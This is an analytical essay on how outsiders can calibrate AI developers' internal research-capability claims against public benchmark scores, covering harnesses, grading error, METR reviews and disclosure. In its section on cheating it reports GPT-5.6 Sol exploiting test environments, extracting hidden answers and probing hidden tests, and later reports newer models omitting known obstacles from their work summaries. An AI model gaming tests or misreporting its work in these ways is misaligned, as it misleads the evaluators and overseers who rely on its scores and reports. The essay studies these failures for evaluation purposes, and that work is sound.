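Larch and the outsiders have to test the same version of each model, and a product name doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic ran its AI research tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, which it judged representative of the final model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. If Fable 5 refused a public task that Mythos 5 had completed internally, an outsider could mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

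Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because everyone can use the same file. For its own models, Larch should publish the exact version and reasoning settings, and keep the version available for as long as outsiders rely on its score. Settings matter enough that Anthropic's index counts the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two models.

### Predicting a stronger model

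The method is least reliable for the prediction outsiders most want, the internal score of the next model, which will probably be stronger than any model used to fit the line. For a new model with a public score of 75%, well within the range of the data, Larch's line predicts an internal score of 31% to 48%. For a public score of 90%, the predicted range is only slightly wider, at 56% to 76%, but it depends on the line staying straight above 79%, where outsiders have no data.

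A few faulty tasks could break that assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in a test put a ceiling on its scores. Suppose 5% of the public tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible to pass. Correcting all the public scores for this leaves the prediction for the model that scored 75% near 40%, but raises the prediction for the model that scored 90% from 67% to 74%.

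The next model may also be of a different kind from the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in model capability forward from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, likely because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That was a forecast over time, but a new training method could also change the relation between public and internal scores. Larch could reduce this risk by publishing an internal score soon after each release, so that outsiders never have to predict more than one model ahead.

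### Epoch AI's common scale

Larch's example uses one public test, but outsiders could use an index that combines many. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI bases it on the method in the paper by Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who apply the item response formula to whole tests instead of single questions. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores on the test rise as models improve.

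The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores connect the tests. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible model-test pairs. To make sure the tests overlapped enough, they left out any model with scores on three or fewer tests.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Anyone who builds a second index from other tests gets a different scale, and needs models or tests that appear in both indexes to convert between the two scales.

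An index seems to predict better than a single test. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from capability, then checked it on the rest. The fit had an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. When they predicted horizons from individual tests instead, the median *R*² was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified, it was negative, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average. This is good evidence for using an index, but METR's tasks are still tests, not a company's daily research.

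### Tuned models and old models

Developers may tune their models to public tests. If Larch has tuned all its models to the same degree, its line already allows for this, but predictions from the line become unreliable when the amount of tuning changes. Suppose Larch trains its next model on many tasks like the public ones, and the public score rises to 90% while the score on internal work stays at 45%. Outsiders would then predict 67% for internal work. They could look for this error by also running the model on tasks written after its training ended.

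Developers also differ in what they train for. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The relation between public and internal scores may therefore differ between Larch's own models and another company's open-weight model, particularly if Larch trains on its own code. Outsiders could allow for this by fitting a separate intercept *a* for each developer, but they would need more than six models.

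Another difficulty is that older models may fail in Larch's harness for reasons unrelated to the tasks. Suppose open-weight A could do 8% of the internal tasks but scores only 2%, because it keeps writing commands in a format that Larch's tools reject. That error would raise the slope from 1.02 to 1.53, and the predicted internal score of a model that scores 90% on the public test from 67% to 81%. The effect is large because A is the weakest model and so is at one end of the line.

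Larch could publish how many of each model's runs ended in such errors, so that outsiders could drop the models with the most. But if they dropped all the older models, the rest would be too similar to show the slope. Larch would do better to adapt its harness so that older models can at least use its tools, and to describe the changes.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic already combines public and internal tests on one scale. It introduced its version of Epoch AI's index in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal and public data, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, and Anthropic therefore calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.

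AECI is closer to an internal result than its name suggests. Epoch AI's method doubles a test's weight if the test is split into two similar ones, so a developer that adds many related internal tests gives them a lot of influence over the score. An outsider could pair each released Claude model's AECI with its public ECI and fit a line, as with Larch. But the two scores would agree partly because AECI also includes public tests, so a score from the internal tests alone would be a fairer check.

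The weak connection between the two sets of data matters less for comparisons among Claude models. If two of them took the same internal tests, the difference between their scores hardly depends on how those tests relate to public ones. But comparing a Claude model with an OpenAI model, or AECI's curve with the public one, depends heavily on that relationship.

Anthropic uses AECI to look for acceleration. It takes the models that set a new high, fits one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, this slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

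The higher ratio is fragile. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so a one-point error in the difference between their scores would change the later rate by about 6 points a year, over a third of the earlier rate. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of tests. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, and the size of the bend varied significantly when the company changed its data or methods.

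### Did Mythos Preview start a faster trend?

Some readers thought the steeper figures might mean progress was becoming much faster. If growth in time horizons sped up by a factor of about 3, the middle of the range, a horizon that had doubled every three months would double every month. The system card for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, suggests less acceleration. Its trend line through eight models, up to Opus 4.6, rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it.

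thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that the old trend had continued and that Mythos Preview was above it because the model is larger. He added that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating it. The slope ratio couldn't register the return to trend, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a new high, and Opus 4.7 did not.

Later cards complicate the size explanation. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Mythos Preview's 4.2-point lead over Opus 4.7 is close to the 4.5 points implied by their distances from the trend line, so the lead doesn't seem to depend much on the larger set of tests. But Opus 5, released in late July, scored 162.1, and Anthropic describes it as the first Opus model above the trend. Size alone can't explain its score unless Opus 5 is also larger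 than its predecessors. It may instead have benefited from methods or data that Anthropic developed for the Mythos models.

The two summer scores also roughly test the faster rates. The table starts from 158.3 for Mythos Preview in April and extends each rate to the dates of the later models.

| Growth after Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, June | Opus 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (old trend) | 160.6 | 162.3 |
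| 28.8 points a year | 163.3 | 166.8 |
| 67.4 points a year | 169.9 | 178.2 |
| Reported score, with 95% range | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) |

Both scores are far below what the fastest rate would give. They look most like a single step up followed by growth at the old rate, but their ranges also allow for growth of 28.8 points a year. The calculation is rough because Anthropic refits the index with each new card, which shifts older scores, and because the starting score also has an error. The autumn estimates from METR and Anthropic of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times the earlier rate point to a lasting but moderate acceleration.

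Epoch AI's public data show an acceleration much earlier. Ho and colleagues found that growth among the leading models of all companies rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024, a ratio of 1.95. Ratios don't depend on a scale's unit, so this one can be compared with Anthropic's even though the scores can't. However, the public ratio covers many companies and an earlier period, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a bend in 2026. With Claude's help, Ramez Naam tried to put Mythos Preview on the public scale and got a less impressive jump, though his figure for the older Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one.

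A bend of this kind is weak evidence by itself. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, their method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling. A detection should then raise that estimate only to about 40%. Anthropic's procedure is similar but not identical, so its false alarm rate could be higher or lower.

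Even a real bend would not show that AI caused it. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to advances made by human researchers, but said it couldn't publish the details. It also estimated that the roughly fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

### Scores that would settle the comparison

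Outsiders could learn much more about the jump if Anthropic published four additional sets of scores:

- separate indexes for public and internal tests, for every Claude model on the trend line
- internal test scores for at least six models that outsiders can run, including weaker open-weight models and some from other companies
- results for Mythos Preview on public tests hard enough that it still fails many of the tasks
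- scores for all these models on one fixed set of tests, with the number of tasks and the error of each score

The separate indexes would show where the jump comes from. If Mythos Preview is about five months ahead of trend on both, the choice between public and internal tests can't explain its lead. A jump only on internal tests could mean that Anthropic had trained the model for its own kind of work, or that its tests measure skills that public ones miss. A jump only on public tests would suggest that the model was tuned to them. Scores for the other companies' models would then help distinguish between these explanations and strengthen the weak connection between the two scales.

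These scores would still not be enough to calibrate claims about research, because a general index can miss the abilities that matter for research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic model, "Model 2", that is only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, which is between one and two months of progress at 13.6 points a year. Yet Model 2 scored much higher than Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic didn't give the model a full range of general skills because it was only for internal use.

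Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so outsiders can't use it to link public and internal scores. They could instead use Opus 4.5 through Opus 5 and a few open-weight models, if Anthropic ran those on the researcher test and published the results. Outsiders could then fit a line directly to a measure of research ability and see whether Model 2 is above it.

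## What must be disclosed about the harness, effort and grading?

Outsiders can rely on a trend line through several models' scores only if everyone ran the tests the same way. Changing the harness or grader can change a score as much as a new generation of models would. An outsider who doesn't know about the change will mistake its effect for a difference in the model or the work.

### One model, two harnesses

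ARC-AGI-3 is a test from ARC Prize made up of puzzle games whose players have to work out the rules for themselves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The score also depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so these percentages are not shares of games solved.

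The harnesses differ in what information Astra retains between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning and condenses long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can change a score, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

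Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, complicates the comparison. The table gives ARC Prize's scores for Astra at each setting and the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
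| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the other harness, so outsiders couldn't apply the effect measured in one to the other. Cost is a poor substitute for the effort setting, because maximum effort was the cheapest option in both harnesses.

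Leaving out the harness has already misled readers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which also corrects the site's own coverage, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

The same mistake would distort a conversion from public scores to internal ones. Suppose the public test that outsiders use for Larch starts preserving reasoning, and the current model's score rises from 79% to 90%. Outsiders using the line through Larch's six models would then predict 67% on internal tasks instead of 45%, even though nothing at Larch had changed.

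ARC Prize plans to keep reporting both scores, because the Standard harness tests all developers' models the same way, while the other score shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Outsiders calibrating claims about research should generally prefer the second score. OpenAI uses the same two settings in Codex, its coding agent, so a test without them is further from how its staff work.

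### When the harness makes little difference

Harness effects are not always large. In February, METR (2026) tested whether the developers' own coding agents would outperform the simpler harnesses it normally uses for its software tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

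METR found no significant difference in time horizon between harnesses for either model. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Claude Code might have needed more tokens, so METR raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Code and Codex, more than better models, produced much of the improvement in practical coding ability during 2025. METR's result is evidence against this for agents working alone. It is weaker evidence about daily work, because people usually check on these agents and redirect them, whereas METR's tasks involve no human input. The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 also differed in a more basic feature, the model's access to its own earlier thinking. An outsider therefore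 can't assume that a harness effect is either large or small.

### How cheating changed a time horizon

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from the same runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

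| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten runs on tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 30%, so its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If METR discards them, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six runs, so the rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours.

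The estimate can then become very high, because METR has few tasks long enough to show where the success rate falls back to 50%. Discarding runs made this worse by leaving METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, not much less than the ratio of 33 Naam found between public capability charts and OpenAI's internal results.

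METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating runs as failures is the best choice for estimating how much usable work a model produces, since a researcher who asked for a working program has no use for stolen test answers. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding the cheating runs would be fair only if the model cheated at random, but it probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard.

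METR thinks that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can also change how often a model cheats, so the same model may cheat less in a developer's own harness. A developer should publish how many cheats it detected at each task length, how it looked for them, and the score under all three rules.

### A minimum record for each run

The developer has to record at least the items below for a score to be comparable with another. Outsiders need the same record for the public test.

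| Record | How leaving it out distorts the conversion |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning effort and active safeguards | If the company tests a stronger version inside, outsiders expect too much from the public version |
| Tools and instructions | Better tools inside raise the internal score, so outsiders underestimate how hard the internal tasks are |
| Context management | If only the public harness deletes earlier reasoning, the public score is too low, and predictions jump when someone fixes the harness |
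| Token and time limits | Tight limits on the public test mostly cut off long tasks, so outsiders underestimate the model on long internal work |
| Attempts, and how the best was chosen | If only the old public scores count the best of several attempts, outsiders predict too little from a new single-attempt score |
| Internet and codebase access | Answers found online raise only the public score, so internal work looks harder than it is |
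| Human interventions | Help raises the internal score, so outsiders overestimate what the model can do alone |
| Treatment of cheating | If the internal grader passes cheats that the public one fails, outsiders predict too many real successes |
| Crashed and excluded runs | If only the internal score leaves out crashes, outsiders expect too many successes per run |

Developers would have to disclose results for each task along with the number of attempts, because adjusting for extra attempts as if every task had the same chance of success can be badly wrong. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent working on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate on single attempts is 50%.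 Counting the best of three attempts raises that to only 62.5%, since extra attempts help only with the mixed tasks, whereas assuming a 50% chance on every task would predict 87.5%.

An outsider who knew only the 62.5% and assumed independent attempts would calculate a single-attempt success rate of 28%. The developer also has to say who or what picked the best attempt. Automatic tests that check against a known answer will find any success among the three, but a researcher without such tests may choose the wrong one, and if the choice is no better than random, the extra attempts don't raise the expected success rate.

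Token limits are easier to handle. METR plotted each agent's score at many token limits, counting any run that had not finished within the limit as a failure. Larch could publish the same curve from runs it has already done, and outsiders could read off the score at the limit their public test uses. The curve can't show how the agent would have behaved if it had known about a tighter limit, but it is much better than a single score with no stated limit.

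An agent with internet access can look up the answer to a coding test. In a 2025 METR experiment on open-source code, the agent sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. The same agent inside Larch would find no published solution to a private task, but it might legitimately find useful code written by a colleague. Larch should therefore say which parts of its codebase the agent could read.

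Crashes and scoring errors can also change results. If 45 of 100 runs succeed and ten crash, the success rate is 45% if the crashes count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. In its harness comparison, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. A developer should report such corrections and any runs it restarted, since a company that investigates only disappointing runs will tend to correct only the errors that made its results look worse.

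METR's usual procedure shows that keeping most of this record is practical. METR chooses a harness on a small set of development tasks, then runs each task from a separate test set six times within token and time limits. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. Larch would need to record much of the same information just to know whether its own scores had changed between models.

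### Code that passes tests but fails review

Two grading methods can give different results even when the record of the run is complete. Public coding tasks usually rely on automatic tests, but a researcher at Larch might reject code that passes them because it is hard to read or breaks something else. METR has measured this difference twice using open-source projects.

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions in detail and judged that none was ready to merge.

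Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Even if the true acceptance rate were about 50%, all four would be rejected one time in sixteen. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, but the agent had done a useful part of the work, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study with actual maintainers. Four of them, from three projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 issues. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

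The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewers. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. Scores from automatic tests were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the adjusted maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

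The effect on time horizons was larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These horizons are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take similar amounts of time, but they show that a developer could make a model seem several times as capable by changing only the grader.

But an outsider shouldn't subtract 24 points from every public score. The gap was 18 points for one project, 23 for another and 43 for the third, and Larch's own standards could be stricter or looser than any of these projects' standards. The agents also couldn't revise their code after a review, which human contributors usually do. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but the growth was not significant among only the models that were the best when released.

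Maintainers are also an imperfect standard. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the main factor in whether a request was merged. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' requests to improve performance and 65% of people's. The median time to merge an agent's request was under two minutes, which leaves little time for careful review. A company that counted merges as successes might be measuring how much its staff trust the agent.

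Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers looked at rejected code for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. That error rate may be higher elsewhere, since people had already screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Research often has no tests that can grade it. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a company lets another model grade this kind of work, outsiders need to know how often that model agrees with expert reviewers.

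### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, and outsiders need a rate for each. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader passes. Specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The reported success rate combines correct passes and false ones:

reported = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

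true rate = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a model grades Larch's internal tasks and passes 45% of them. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8, the true success rate is 0.25/0.7, or 36%. Out of 100 tasks, the agent completes about 36, and the grader passes 32 of those. It also passes 13 of the 64 failures, for a total of 45. If specificity is 0.95 instead, the true rate is 0.40/0.85, or 47%. The 45% figure could therefore be too high or too low, depending on an error rate Larch hasn't published.

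METR's adjustment for strict maintainers uses the same formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that maintainers never accept bad code. If they accepted 10% of it, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 41% instead of 50%.

False passes inflate scores most on hard tasks, because there are more failures to pass by mistake. If an agent really completes 10% of Larch's longest tasks, the grader with a specificity of 0.8 would pass 27%, and two-thirds of those passes would be false. Disclosing one error rate for all tasks isn't enough, especially as long research tasks are probably harder to grade than short ones.

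Outsiders can also use the formula to estimate the highest rate at which a grader could have passed failed work. OpenAI gave no error rate for the AI classifier in its September report, but it later reported a success rate of only 13% in March on tasks of four to eight hours. Even if all those sessions had failed, the classifier would have wrongly passed only about 13% of them, so its specificity was at least about 87%. If that still applied in October and its sensitivity was 0.9, the reported 35% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 39%. That range is fairly narrow, but outsiders had to guess the sensitivity.

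### Which error rates should accompany a result?

To measure its grader's errors, Larch could have researchers check 100 random tasks that the grader passed and 100 that it failed. Suppose they confirm 71% of the passes and find that 6.5% of the failures were really successes. Since the grader passed 45% of all tasks and failed 55%, the true success rate would be 0.45 × 71% + 0.55 × 6.5%, or about 36%, with a margin of error of about 5 points from the checking. At half an hour each, the 200 checks would take 100 hours.

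Larch should publish sensitivity and specificity as well as these percentages. The share of passes that are correct depends on how often the agent succeeds, so it changes when the agent improves. If a later model completes 60% of tasks, the same grader would report 62%. From that 62%, an outsider would calculate a true success rate of 47% using the old 71% and 6.5%, or the correct 60% using sensitivity and specificity.

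Even those two rates can change, because a better agent may write more convincing accounts of failed work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which says the two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A grader that relies on the agent's summary would probably pass more failures as a result. Developers should therefore repeat the human check whenever they change the agent or the grader.

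A model-graded success rate should come with:

- the number of tasks that people checked, and how the company chose them
- sensitivity and specificity for each length and broad kind of task, with the counts behind them
- how often two people agreed when they checked the same work separately
- what the grader could see, including whether it relied on the agent's own summary
- the versions of the agent and grader that the check covered

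Agreement between people matters because METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the code their projects had already merged. If Larch's researchers disagree as often, their verdicts can't serve as a precise standard for the grader. For graders with more than two verdicts, such as Claude's ratings of Anthropic's work on the six automation levels, the company should publish how often each human rating occurred with each model rating.

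### Do these disclosures give away a valuable harness?

Companies may object that an internal harness is a trade secret. The objection is reasonable, since the right harness can make a model much more useful and a competitor could copy a good method for managing long tasks. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's autumn report.

But a large harness effect doesn't always come from a secret. Any customer can turn on the two settings that tripled Sol's score, and OpenAI itself published the explanation. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. Disclosing token limits, the number of attempts and the rule for counting crashes would reveal even less, because these describe how the company measured its result, not how the harness works.

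Releasing the whole harness would let outsiders run public tasks with it and measure its effect themselves, but this is more than they need just to calibrate Larch's claims. Larch would have to reveal its prompts and tools, and some tools may be useless without access to its private systems. The release would also become outdated whenever Larch changed the harness.

A written description of the settings takes little work and can leave out the prompts and code. But a reader could not have known from descriptions alone that Astra's score would differ by 36 points between ARC Prize's two harnesses at maximum effort, or that METR would find no clear difference between Claude Code and ReAct.

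Larch could measure the effect by running the same public tasks in its own harness and in a common public one. Competitors would learn how much the private harness helps but not how it works. The cost is modest for a large developer. Astra's two runs at maximum effort cost about $43,000 together. METR says a full time horizon measurement, with about 1,000 runs, usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition in AI research.

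A company might put less effort into the public harness to make its own look better, or choose public tasks that suit it. Larch could reduce this risk by letting an outsider choose the tasks and by publishing the logs of the public runs. The common harness also has to be good enough not to severely limit the model, as ARC Prize's Standard harness may do for models that rely on their earlier reasoning.

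The effect on public tasks may differ from the effect on Larch's own work, so Larch could also run the public harness on a random sample of its internal tasks, have the same reviewers grade both samples, and publish only the scores. If the model succeeded on 62% of public tasks of similar length and 36% of internal ones, the 26-point difference couldn't be due to the harness or the reviewers. Larch would have to adapt the public harness to its private systems, but it wouldn't have to release its own harness or any internal tasks.

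## What can outside evaluators check that the public cannot?

Even with every table and record described so far, readers could not check Larch's figures themselves. Larch could let an outside evaluator check them through structured access, which means defined access to non-public models, tasks or records under agreed conditions. This access has roughly four levels, each supporting a different part of a conversion between public and internal scores.

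| Depth of access | What the evaluator can certify | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Reading internal evidence | The published figure matches the company's own records, definitions and exclusions | Whether the records are complete and the grading was right |
| Watching or re-running internal tests | The model gets this score with this harness, and the score moves by so much when one condition changes | Whether the test resembles daily research |
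| Running the evaluator's sealed tasks in the company's environment | The company's harness and grader shift scores by so much on tasks the company has never seen | How the model copes with the company's own code |
| Sampling real work records | The success rate, task mix and amount of human help in actual research | Work that staff do without an agent |

### Reading the evidence: a survey of 16 staff

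Reading takes the least effort of the four. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks, it received the unredacted text, a draft of the company's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. An evaluator with this access can check whether a summary matches the evidence, but only the evidence the company hands over.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows both the value and the limits of outside review. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for those tests to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR examined that survey in detail.

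The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% or 49% had to choose this answer, so even if all 16 chose it, their average estimate could be anywhere from zero to just under 50%.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message, then reported that they had been forecasting a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer, and METR said Anthropic had miscounted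 the missing answer as a negative. Anthropic was expected to correct this, so METR also wrote an updated review that accounted for the correction.

The follow-ups changed the result a great deal. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, the five original answers that implied more risk would mean that between 11% and 59% of all staff disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR was concerned that following up only with people who gave such answers can move the result in only one direction. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may have biased the result in the same direction. Staff read in its title and introduction that it would help rule in or out ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety rules, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

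METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone. It relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

METR used public evidence to support a claim that the internal evidence could not support. This can work for a coarse claim about a model well short of the threshold. It would help much less in deciding whether Larch's success rate is 45% or 35%, and it will become less useful as models get closer to replacing junior researchers. METR also objected to the argument itself, because progress might speed up dramatically without full automation. For example, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

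METR recommended several changes:

- an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a free choice of percentage
- more respondents, with a description of what access each had to the model and for how long
- neutral wording
- other measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research

The first three would improve the survey, but probably not enough for calibration. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers that month, asking how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 for March 2025 and by 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic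 for more basic details about a later staff survey, including the wording of the question and how long people spent answering.

The terms of the May review gave Anthropic a lot of control over publication. A mutual confidentiality agreement let the company check the text for sensitive information, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It redacted nothing and did not use the veto. Readers still have to allow for a possible veto, because if a company blocked the harshest reviews, the published ones would be more favorable than the full set. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that the review was under way. METR says it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

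METR's review also took two months, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. A month before it came out, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

### Re-running tests and bringing sealed ones

An evaluator who can run the internal tests doesn't have to trust the company's logs. Suppose Larch's 45% comes from 300 internal tasks, and an evaluator picks 60 at random and runs them again. The evaluator can then compare each new result with the one Larch recorded for the same task. If results normally change between pass and fail on 10% of tasks from one run to the next, the difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 13 for the new score alone. A drop of 15 points would therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

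The evaluator can also change one condition at a time, for example by removing human help or using the public test's token limit. This would directly measure how much several of the possible causes contribute to Larch's 34-point gap, without releasing any tasks.

Re-running can't reveal whether Larch chose tasks that suit its model, or trained on them. The evaluator needs sealed tasks, which it has kept secret from Larch, to check that. If it runs them both inside Larch and in the evaluator's own harness, they work as anchor tasks that Larch could neither pick nor train on. METR usually evaluates a model in METR's own harness, which produces something close to a public score but doesn't measure the effect of the company's harness.

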